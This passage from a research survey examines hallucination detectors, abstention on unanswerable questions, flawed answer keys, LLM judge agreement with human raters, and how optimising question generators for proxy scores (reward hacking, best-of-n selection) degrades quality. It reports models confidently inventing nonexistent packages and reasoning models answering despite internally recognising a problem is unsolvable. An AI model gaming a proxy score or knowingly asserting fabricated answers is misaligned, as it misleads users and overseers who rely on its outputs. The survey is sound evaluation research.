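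Models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. With semantic entropy as the measure, the figures for the instruction-tuned Mistral model were 23% on one question set and 31% on the other. Simhi and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a lax threshold doesn't explain the result. If a model gets about 10% of known questions wrong after a change of prompt, it is confidently wrong on roughly 1% to 4% of the questions it knows. That share is small, but a filter based on uncertainty will miss these errors. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones. Classifiers that use the model's hidden states did better.

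Rewording the prompt can expose some stable errors, since the same model gave the right answer under a plainer prompt. Confident errors most need this check, but they recurred across prompts more often than other errors did, so rewording is less effective at exposing them. The models tested date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters.

Unanswerable requests can produce even more agreement. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 programming requests that no program can satisfy as worded. Some requests name a package that doesn't exist, while others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. The models invented something in 54% of cases, refused in 31%, and gave a sound reply in the rest, for instance by correcting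 a misspelled name.

In about 66% of the hallucinations, the model answered confidently and gave the user no warning. This share is approximate because the LLM judge and the human labellers agreed on the type of behaviour for only 67% of hallucinations. When asked to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, an invented JavaScript package, 16 of the 17 models responded as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

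Agreement between models is poor evidence that a package exists, so asking a second model is a weak check. At least 16 of the 17 models answered 33 of the requests as if the package existed, and all 17 did so for 11 of them. Dasu and colleagues collected only one response per request from each model, nearly always with random sampling turned off, so their results don't show whether one model would repeat the same invented details. If it did, a consistency score would be low and would not flag them. If it invented new options each time, a score that checks each claim separately could catch them.

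Which request was made explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and which model answered explained 15%. Answerability can't account for much of that 34%, because most of the requests were impossible. The requests differed in how ordinary they looked. The models made up code for 94% of requests that named a nonexistent package from npm, the JavaScript registry, but for only 14% of those that misspelled a real package. Presenting a request as internal documentation, rather than as a question from a learner or a casual asker, raised the hallucination rate by about 21 percentage points. A risk predictor trained on these results would learn to recognise requests that lead models to hallucinate, and would rate a misspelled package name as fairly safe.

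Size helped more with mathematical and logical impossibilities, where the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for those with at least 80 billion parameters. On plausible names for things that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that a specification contradicts itself, but it has to look up whether someone has published a package.

### Does abstention mark the unanswerable questions?

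A model's refusals could be a better sign of answerability than its uncertainty if it refuses unanswerable questions and attempts hard ones. In the coding experiment, only 1 of the models' 1,547 responses to solvable control requests was a refusal, so a refusal was strong evidence of a problem with the request. However, the models also answered most of the impossible requests.

Results from 2025 show why a test needs both unanswerable and answerable questions. As described earlier, Llama 3.1 405B treated only 7% of invented animals and brands as real, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. But Bang and colleagues also asked the models short factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, which should all be answerable. Llama declined 57% of these and GPT-4o declined 4%. Llama's low rate of accepting invented things therefore partly reflects a general reluctance to answer. If a refusal counts as flagging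 a question as unanswerable, GPT-4o correctly flagged 58% of the invented things and wrongly flagged 4% of the answerable questions, while Llama correctly flagged 93% and wrongly flagged 57%. The comparison is rough because the two tests ask for different kinds of answer.

AbstentionBench is broader, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made hardly any difference.

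Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and abstention dropped by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science problems. They made some of these problems by removing everything before the final question, including the numbers needed to solve it. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Giving the models more tokens to reason with raised their accuracy on answerable problems but generally lowered abstention further. The researchers identified abstentions with a small LLM judge, which was 88% accurate on a sample checked by people.

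In some of these cases, the reasoning models expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. In the 2026 coding results, 19% of the hallucinations likewise came with a warning that the requested item might not exist or might be impossible. One likely reason models answer anyway is that common grading rules reward guessing over abstaining.

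The models in AbstentionBench's published tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do much better on at least some of the same material. In the 2026 test described in the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions. These models were given a passage and an instruction to abstain, which made the task easier. The open models in the coding test had neither, and even the best of them, also from 2026, made something up for 23% of the requests.

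### The reference problem

All of these results depend on the answer keys. When the key for an unanswerable question is "no answer", abstention counts as correct. If the key is wrong, the benchmark penalises a truthful response. The table shows this for items like those in SQuAD 2.0, based on the lighthouse passage.

| Question | Stored key | Model's response | Grade | True to the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
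| Q4: In what year did the tower reopen after the storm damaged it? | No answer | "The storm didn't damage the tower" | Correct | Yes |
| Q4 | 1934 | "The storm didn't damage the tower" | Wrong | Yes |
| Q4 | 1934 | "1934" | Correct | No |
| How long was Tom Lunn keeper? | No answer | "44 years" | Hallucination | Yes |
| Q5: Who was keeper when the storm destroyed the cottage? | Ada Lunn | "Tom Lunn" | Hallucination | Yes |

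In the fourth row, an annotator missed that the answer follows from three dates and durations in the passage. Such mistakes inflate the reported hallucination rate. If the 7% labelling error that SQuAD 2.0's makers found also holds for the 5,010 unanswerable questions in the 2026 test, about 350 of them are answerable. A perfect reader would answer those 350, and the benchmark would count the answers as hallucinations, for a rate of 7%. Claude's reported rate was 8.5%. The 7% comes from a sample of only 100, so the true error rate could be several points higher or lower, and these figures are not enough to work out how much of the 8.5% is hallucination.

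Wrong answer keys also distort tests of the scores themselves. If a model always answers Q5 with "Tom Lunn", its uncertainty is rightly low, but the wrong key makes this count as a confident hallucination that the score missed. The HACK experiment counts every answer that differs from the key as a hallucination, and it would also classify a model that gives this answer six times out of six as lacking the relevant knowledge. Simhi and colleagues read 40 supposed hallucinations and found only one that was essentially correct. That is reassuring for their short trivia answers, but it wouldn't apply to machine-written items with more wrong keys.

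Dasu and colleagues reduced the problem by writing a sentence for the judge on why nobody can satisfy each request. The judge then agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses. A key for Q4 that reads "No answer: the storm left the tower undamaged" would likewise let a grader accept a response that corrects the premise and mark 1934 wrong.

### When it is enough to flag trouble

The strongest case for the scores is that they can be useful without identifying the cause of a problem. A system could answer when uncertainty is low and otherwise search for sources, ask the user a question or pass the query to a person. Answering straight away is a bad idea when the sampled answers vary widely, whether the model lacks the knowledge or the question is ambiguous. The proof from Tomov and colleagues supports this use for questions with one right answer, which include many everyday factual questions.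 Even when Goloburda and colleagues mixed all three types of question in their tests, semantic entropy achieved 42.5% of the possible improvement over random rejection.

That may well be enough for routing a query. A false alarm on a question with several valid answers causes only an unnecessary search, and a missed error is no worse than having no score, as long as people don't take a low score as proof that the answer is right. If there is an easy direct check, it's better to run it on every query. For example, looking up a package name in the package registry catches an invented package even if the model's description of it is completely confident.

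Routing gets harder when the system has to choose what to do next, because it then needs to know whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks a fact. A search can supply a missing birthday but can't reveal which Lunn the user meant, and asking the user to clarify won't help if the question is clear but concerns an obscure fact.

To certify a test item, its author has to establish that the question has exactly one right answer and that the answer key records it. A low score doesn't establish this, because a model may read Q3 as a question about Ada every time. A high score isn't evidence against the item, because a model's answers also vary on good hard questions. An author who kept only items with low uncertainty would lose many of the questions that separate strong students from weak ones, and would still keep some ambiguous ones.

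### Attempts to separate the causes

The answers alone don't contain enough information, so newer methods use other information. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by counting the ways to read a question, without answering it. An LLM lists possible clarifications, and the method merges those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the remaining interpretations. For Q3, the LLM might list "Ada Lunn", "the first keeper" and "Tom Lunn". The first two are the same person, so merging them leaves two interpretations with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. An optional step replaces these shares with the LLM's estimate of how plausible each interpretation is. This matters when one interpretation is much more likely than the others, as with "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which most people ask about the American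 bill.

Earlier methods also generated clarifications, but then answered the question under each one and compared the answers. Nahum and colleagues show that this can miss ambiguity or find it where there is none. If a model has information only about Ada, it may answer "19 years" under both readings, and the question will look unambiguous. The opposite error occurs when a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same reading. Sometimes different readings have the same answer. For example, the same building is the world's tallest by roof height and by highest occupied floor. Such a question is ambiguous but harmless as a test item, so an item writer might prefer a method that takes the answers into account.

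Across three benchmarks of ambiguous questions, counting interpretations detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method based on answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, but its accuracy is too low for certifying items. If 100 of 1,000 items are ambiguous, a filter with this AUROC that catches 60 of them would typically also reject about 370 of the 900 clear ones. The ambiguous share would fall only from 10% of all items to 7% of those that pass.

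A system can learn to recognise ambiguity from examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a signal of ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty scores. However, its models need such labels for training, and many subjects have none.

In *U-Space*, published in October 2026, Braun, Loose and colleagues look inside the model for the causes of its uncertainty. They distinguish four kinds: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and a general kind with no particular cause. For each kind, they collect words that express it and words that express the matching certainty. They then translate both lists into the space of the model's hidden states and take the difference as a direction. They compare each token's hidden state with the four directions to see which kind it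 resembles most. The method requires no training on right and wrong answers and no repeated sampling.

Braun and colleagues compute a single score by measuring how closely the state at the end of the model's reasoning aligns with these directions and multiplying the result by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. On three open reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.678 for semantic entropy. Counting the tokens in the response gave 0.686, because models tend to write more when they get something wrong. Among responses of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.524 for the token count but only to 0.693 for the new score, so the new score captures more than length.

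There is less evidence that the scores can identify why an answer is wrong than that they can predict wrong answers. In one example, Qwen3.5 answers a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia. The scores indicate "incompleteness" where the answer notes that Shakespeare never specifies his handedness, and "conflicting evidence" where it sets Hamlet's love against his cruelty. Both readings are plausible, but the scores also indicate general uncertainty at the final word, "her", for no obvious reason. In another experiment, pushing the hidden states along the ambiguity direction made a model less confident in what it was writing. This shows that the direction influences the model's behaviour, but a model can also lose confidence when the question is unambiguous.

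The main experiments don't test the four readings on questions whose cause of uncertainty is known. The three-version questions from Goloburda and colleagues would allow this test. If the ambiguity reading works, it should rise on the vague version and stay low on a clear question that the model gets wrong.

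## How well do the scores agree with human judges?

LLM judges agree fairly well with people on whether a short answer is correct, but scores that compare wording do much worse. In one comparison on generated questions, 15 automatic metrics agreed only weakly with human ratings of answerability. Some of the measured disagreement comes from faults in the human labels.

### How word overlap distorted tests of detectors

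Researchers need to know which answers are wrong before they can measure how well a detector such as semantic entropy finds hallucinations. Many have used ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, and have counted any answer scoring below 0.3 as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this rule on 200 answers that Mistral 7B gave to questions people had typed into Google. Three annotators judged each answer, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80. GPT-4o mini, used as an LLM judge, evaluated the same answers.

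| Labelling method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| LLM judge | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

These figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinated answers. Both methods caught 67 of them, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. (One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which contradicts the paper's own table and abstract.)

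The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because the team deliberately chose many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. On the full question sets, ROUGE's precision measured against the judge's verdicts averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of ROUGE's false alarms come from answer length. If the reference is a single word and a correct answer of n words contains it, the score is 2 ÷ (n + 1), so every correct answer longer than five words falls below 0.3. For Q1, "The lighthouse opened in 1871" gets 0.33 and passes, but "The Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871" gets 0.25 and counts as a hallucination. ROUGE can also pass a false answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5.

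These errors change how good the detectors appear to be. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three question sets, first with ROUGE labels and then with the judge's labels. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words in its answer, and EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across several sampled answers. The detector in the last row uses only the number of tokens in the answer.

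| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats every other detector for both models, as one would expect if the labels largely reflect length. With the judge's labels, length loses much of its advantage, and so does EigenScore, whose values correlate with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

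The paper's abstract cites a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google questions. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the paper divides the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. It is also an extreme case, because ROUGE accepted only 8% of Mistral's answers to these questions, while the judge accepted 39%. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's.

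Answer length carries some information because the wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. EigenScore reached 0.747 and 0.694, and semantic entropy reached 0.773 and 0.732. A new detector should therefore have to beat answer length before anyone credits it with detecting anything about meaning. Semantic entropy beats it for both models in these averages, though not by much for Mistral.

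The team also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC measured with ROUGE on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE matched the judge's labels better than BERTScore, BLEU and two trained consistency metrics did, so switching to one of them wouldn't have solved the problem. ROUGE's AUROC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, which means it ranks answers reasonably well. Much of the error comes from applying a single cut-off to answers of very different lengths.

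The judge's labels are also flawed because they count refusals as hallucinations. When Llama was given example answers, it refused 692 of the 3,610 Google questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labeled as hallucinations. A detector therefore gets credit for flagging answers like "I don't know".

### How accurate are LLM judges?

Other studies report similar accuracy for judges of answers. In *SECA* (2025), which searches for rewordings that make models hallucinate, an LLM evaluator agreed with one human annotator on 88% of items, with a kappa of 0.75. Its precision and recall were both 0.90. These figures imply that about 60% of the items were positive and that the evaluator correctly passed about 85% of the rest.

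An automated judge can agree with people less often when the topic changes. *SimXAI* (2026) tested one on conversations in which a system explains another model's predictions. The judge agreed with people on whether a user's question depended on earlier turns about 90% of the time for sentiment analysis, but 76.6% of the time for heart rate prediction. It agreed with them on whether responses were faithful to the explanation tool's output around 90% of the time.

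A judge can also agree with people most of the time while catching almost none of the errors. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people and two LLM judges checked 130 readouts of a coding model's goals for faithfulness. People accepted 122 and rejected 8, so a judge that accepted every readout would have agreed with them 94% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Accepted readouts it also accepted | Rejected readouts it also rejected | Cohen's kappa |
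|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.2% | 119 of 122 | 6 of 8 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 121 of 122 | 1 of 8 | 0.18 |
| Accepting everything | 93.8% | 122 of 122 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The last row is calculated for a rule that accepts every readout. GPT-5's agreement is exactly the same as that rule's. With only eight rejected readouts, we don't know precisely how well either judge finds faults, but the agreement figures alone would have suggested that the two judges were nearly equal.

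The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 LLM judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 samples, using both correlation and kappa. Correlation alone would miss a judge that is uniformly too harsh. When a judge is used as a filter, the most useful figures are the share of faulty items it flags and the share of sound items it passes, which kappa combines into one number.

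### When the human label is wrong

A summary is faithful, by the usual definition, only if the source supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule when they give a whole summary a single label. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary of the lighthouse passage is wrong, the summary scores 0 under this rule, but the average over its sentences is 0.67. An annotator who goes by overall impression may call it faithful.

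Five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged every sentence in the summaries from four benchmarks. Their verdicts were combined by the strict rule and by averaging, and both results were compared with the human labels. On two benchmarks, the average correlated better with the human labels for all five judges, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. For the largest judge, Qwen3 32B, the correlation on the HaluEval benchmark was 0.39 with the strict rule and 0.47 with the average.

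Errors by the LLM judges alone could explain this difference. If a judge is wrong about 10% of sentences, independently of one another, the strict rule will fail about 34% of fully faithful four-sentence summaries, while the average will barely change. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived the highest error rate at which their test still works, and checked 492 sentences by hand. All five judges had error rates below that limit. Qwen3 32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.

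Rereading individual summaries gives more direct evidence. On one benchmark, AggreFact-Other, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. On the other three benchmarks, the share was 2% to 14%. An annotator reread 78 of the flagged sentences and found that the source didn't support 61 of them.

When metrics are ranked by their agreement with human annotators, a metric can rank higher by missing the same small errors the annotators miss. A stricter, more accurate metric would agree with them less.

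*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also reports that human labels miss hallucinations. Two people re-examined summaries on which the dataset label, a GPT model and a Gemini model disagreed. They found hallucinations in 83% of 41 summaries from one dataset and 73% of 100 from another. The models' accuracy rose when the new labels replaced the old ones. Some of that rise comes from the study's design, because it kept the original label whenever both models agreed with it, so errors shared by all three were not corrected.

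### Ratings of generated questions

For generated questions, *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed comparison of scores with human ratings. It contains 3,000 questions on 200 passages, each question with an intended answer. For each passage, 14 questions came from models or model settings and one was the human reference question. Three postgraduate students rated every question from 1 to 3 on seven qualities, including answerability (the passage gives the question a distinct answer) and answer consistency (the intended answer fits the question).

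The table gives each automatic metric's correlation with the human ratings. "Reference" means the metric compares the question with the human-written one.

| Metric | Compares with | Answerability | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQUGE | Passage and key | 0.211 | 0.561 |
| UniEval | No reference question | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| GPTScore, source version | Passage | 0.148 | 0.236 |
| BLEURT | Reference | 0.144 | 0.271 |
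| METEOR | Reference | 0.131 | 0.253 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.131 | 0.231 |
| QSTS | Reference | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.127 | 0.233 |
| Q-BLEU4 | Reference | 0.113 | 0.198 |
| GPTScore, reference version | Reference | 0.106 | 0.187 |
| MoverScore | Reference | 0.101 | 0.188 |
| BARTScore, reference version | Reference | 0.092 | 0.190 |
| BLEU-4 | Reference | 0.080 | 0.162 |
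| BARTScore, source version | Passage | 0.018 | −0.015 |
| QRelScore | Passage | −0.026 | −0.025 |

No metric's correlation with answerability exceeds about 0.21. Even RQUGE, which has the highest correlation, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings (0.21 squared). Nema and Khapra designed Q-BLEU4, a version of BLEU, to capture answerability, but its correlation is only 0.113, compared with 0.080 for plain BLEU.

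RQUGE does far better on answer consistency, where it accounts for about 31% of the variation. This fits its method, which is to answer the question and compare the result with the intended answer. Questions that GPT-3.5 wrote without examples averaged 2.82 for answerability, almost the same as the 2.83 for human questions, but their answer consistency was only 2.16, compared with 2.77 for human questions. GPT-3.5 often wrote a sound question whose answer differed from the intended one, and a metric that relies on the intended answer would penalise such a question.

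LLM judges agreed with human ratings of answerability more than the other metrics did, but the agreement was still weak. On a subset of 450 questions, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 correlated with the ratings at 0.296 when asked directly and at 0.356 when it reasoned step by step. RQUGE reached 0.250 on the same questions. Newer judges may be more accurate, but these figures don't support assuming that a model that judges answers reliably will also judge questions reliably.

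The correlations are low partly because most questions were good, with an average answerability rating of 2.79 out of 3. The correlation therefore depends on how a metric scores a small number of faulty questions. A metric whose scores vary widely among the good questions, for instance because some share more words with the reference, will correlate poorly even if it gives the worst questions low scores.

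Comparing questions with a reference has a more basic flaw, because a passage can support many good questions. In *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues had people write a second reference question for items in two standard datasets. A good metric should rate a human-validated question at least as highly as machine-written ones, but the reference-based metrics did not.

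### Validity and diversity

*YourBench* asks people about validity more directly. Annotators accepted about 85% of its questions, but they rated only questions that had already passed an automatic filter. The generating model has to quote the passage in support of each answer, and the filter keeps a question only if the quotations closely match the source text. A question can pass this check and still be unclear or have more than one answer, and annotators rejected roughly one in seven of the questions they rated.

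Validity also differed between the 26 models that wrote the questions. People accepted 96% of the questions from o3 mini, 93% from Gemma 3 27B and 91% from Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the 2,000 rated questions were spread evenly, each model had about 77, so a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The order of these three is therefore uncertain, although o3 mini's true rate is probably above the average.

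The models that wrote the most valid questions generally didn't write the most varied ones. *YourBench* measured diversity by representing each question's meaning numerically, then calculating how far apart the questions were and how evenly they were spread over topics. Qwen2.5 32B scored highest, at 0.93, but its validity was somewhat lower. Questions from o3 mini were the most valid but had low diversity, and many were routine. A model that keeps to simple facts is less likely to write an ambiguous question, so a high validity rate can partly result from asking simple questions. DeepSeek V3 scored well on both measures, which suggests that a model can write questions that are both valid and varied.

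### How rater disagreement limits a metric

If human ratings contain random errors, even a metric that tracks the true quality perfectly can't correlate perfectly with them. The highest correlation it can reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items. Averaging several raters increases the reliability. If a is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, then

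R = k × a ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × a)

and the highest possible correlation is √R.

Fu and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters. Alpha for answerability was 0.354 in the first round. If we take that as a rough estimate of a single rater's reliability, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.62, and a perfect metric could reach a correlation of at most 0.79 with that average. With only one rater, the limit would be 0.59.

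The raters then reviewed inconsistent scores and discussed their disagreements, which raised alpha to 0.661 and the limit to 0.92. The 0.92 is probably too high, because raters who have talked to each other no longer make independent errors. But even with the lower first-round limit, correcting for rater noise would raise the best GPT-4 result only from 0.356 to about 0.45, so rater noise explains little of the gap.

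A judge can agree with a person more closely than a second person does, though many readers take the agreement between two people to be the maximum. In the study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues described in the first section, one person's ratings of answers correlated with another's at 0.85. A perfect judge could have reached a correlation of 0.92 with one of those people. The model judge reached 0.77.

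For *YourBench*, the limit may be much lower. Its annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, but by the first section's estimate this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.15. The annotators may therefore agree on most questions yet disagree about which ones are faulty. If kappa is roughly the reliability of one rater, even a perfect score could correlate with the average of three raters at no more than about 0.6.

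The formula assumes that the raters' errors are random. If people and a metric make the same mistakes, such as overlooking the same false sentence in a long summary, their correlation can exceed the limit even if the metric is inaccurate.

Readers often can't calculate such a limit because many studies don't report how well their annotators agree. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Twenty-seven gave no agreement figure. Of the others, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and only 2 low. The survey suggests that researchers who found poor agreement may have chosen not to report it, so the published figures probably overstate how consistent annotators are.

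The evaluations also measured different things. Most compared the output with the source. Only seven papers checked it against outside knowledge, and eleven didn't make clear what their annotators had used. Five gave no definition of hallucination. One medical study included missing information in its definition, so an incomplete but true answer could count as hallucinated. Another gave the label 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct, gibberish also gets this". Only six evaluations gave their annotators examples. The same metric could therefore agree with one evaluation's labels and disagree with another's.

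Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers state what counts as the source of truth, whether hallucinations include unverifiable claims or only contradicted ones, and how finely annotators should classify errors. They also ask reviewers not to reject a paper just for low agreement between annotators, since some items are hard to judge. Their own survey didn't measure agreement. One author read each paper, and two authors later rechecked the entries.

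### The same judge on better questions

When a generator produces fewer invalid questions, a larger share of the questions a judge flags are actually valid, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose an LLM judge flags 90% of invalid questions and passes 80% of valid ones, which is close to the performance of the answer judge in *The Illusion of Progress*. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions from a weak generator and 1,000 from a strong one.

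| | 30% invalid | 3% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid questions flagged | 270 of 300 | 27 of 30 |
| Valid questions flagged | 140 of 700 | 194 of 970 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 66% | 12% |
| Agreement with people | 83% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Invalid share of the questions that pass | 5.1% | 0.4% |

Agreement hardly changes, but 194 of the 221 questions flagged from the strong generator are good. Discarding them all to remove the 27 bad ones may be acceptable if replacements are easy to generate, because very few bad questions remain. But if a teacher has to review every flagged question, most of that work will be unnecessary.

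The judge's overall figures also understate the improvement. It flags 41% of the weak generator's questions and 22% of the strong one's, so invalid questions seem to have fallen by about half when they have actually fallen by nine tenths. If the judge's accuracy is known, one can correct for this:

true invalid share = (flagged share − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2)

This gives the correct shares, 30% and 3%. But when faults are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed pass rate. If the judge passed 78% of the strong generator's valid questions instead of 80%, the formula would estimate that nearly 6% of that generator's questions were invalid, about twice the true share.

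A better generator can also change the mix of faults, and with it the share of invalid questions that the judge catches. Suppose that 200 of the weak generator's 300 invalid questions have no answer in the passage and 100 are ambiguous. If the judge flags 98% of the first kind and 74% of the second, it flags 90% overall. If the strong generator's 30 invalid questions are all ambiguous, the judge will flag only about 22 of them, so its overall rate will be about 74% instead of 90%.

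The remedy is to collect new human labels whenever the generator changes, but better questions require more labels because fewer of the questions are invalid. A random sample of 200 questions from the strong generator would contain about six invalid ones, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 90% of invalid questions from one that catches 60%.

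## What happens when a question generator is optimised for the score?

The agreement figures in the last section mostly describe questions that nobody had selected for high scores. They may not hold once a developer trains a generator to raise the score or keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. Optimising for a score usually raises it but can also make the questions worse, as human raters found in experiments from 2019 and 2020. Some rewards have improved the questions, including one learned from expert ratings.

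### Goodhart's law in numbers

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* how this happens when developers train a model on a proxy for quality. At first, outputs with higher scores are better. With stronger optimisation, the model produces outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from. The evaluator judges these less accurately, and their scores depend mostly on superficial features that usually accompany quality.

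Best-of-n selection can show the same effect without any training. Suppose a generator's candidate questions on the lighthouse passage fall into three groups:

- 60% are valid and score 0.8.
- 35% are plainly defective, such as "Who designed the tower?", and score 0.2.
- 5% are defective but fool the scorer and score 0.95. Q4 could be one of these, because the passage mentions the tower, the storm and the year 1934.

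The system writes n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps a valid question if no candidate fools the scorer and at least one is valid. The probability that no candidate fools the scorer is 0.95ⁿ, but this includes the case where all n are plainly defective, which has probability 0.35ⁿ. Therefore

P(kept question is valid) = 0.95ⁿ − 0.35ⁿ.

| Candidates (n) | Kept question is valid | Kept question fools the scorer | Average score of kept question |
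|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 81% | 14% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 80% | 19% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 36% | 64% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 8% | 92% | 0.94 |

The first few extra candidates help because they make it unlikely that every candidate is plainly defective. Beyond three candidates, each extra one mostly adds another chance of drawing a defective question that scores well. With ten candidates, selection is no better than keeping the first question the model writes, and with 20 it is much worse. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the questions were still improving.

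This scorer is very good by the usual standards. Across unselected candidates, its scores correlate with validity at 0.85, compared with 0.36 for the best LLM judge of answerability in *QGEval*. Its AUROC is 0.875. Its few errors are so harmful because they are all at the top of the score range, and best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring candidates.

Real scores vary within each group, and the outcome then depends on how widely they spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses right and wrong answers whose scores follow normal distributions, and the same mathematics applies to valid and defective questions. Let valid questions have mean score μᵥ and standard deviation σᵥ, and defective ones μ_d and σ_d. Selection helps at first and hurts later if valid questions score higher on average (μᵥ > μ_d) but the scores of defective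 ones vary more (σ_d > σᵥ). The highest of n draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the best defective question catches up with the best valid one at about

n* = exp[(μᵥ − μ_d)² ÷ (2(σ_d − σᵥ)²)].

If valid questions score 0.7 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and defective ones score 0.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, n* is about 90. Increasing the second standard deviation to 0.25 reduces n* to about 7. The formula is only a rough guide, and n* is not the best n. But the formula does show that a small change in the spread of the defective questions' scores can make a safe number of candidates unsafe.

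Some kinds of error in a score never cause quality to decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 candidates, scoring each candidate as its true quality plus a random error. In most settings the errors had half the standard deviation of quality, so the score mainly measured quality. With normally distributed errors, the quality of the selected candidate kept rising. With heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, quality began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 candidates in five of six settings.

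### Training on automatic rewards

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tested whether popular automatic scores make good training targets. Their generator took a SQuAD passage with a marked answer and produced a question for that answer. They first trained it to imitate human questions, then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn higher rewards more likely. One reward was the F1 score of a question-answering model on the generated question. Another was based on the probability a language model assigned to the wording.

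Training usually raised the rewards, but people rated the questions lower. Three workers rated 300 generated questions from 1 to 5. After training on the question-answering and language-model rewards together, average relevance fell from 3.12 to 2.75 and fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05. Human-written questions scored 4.72 for relevance and 4.67 for fluency.

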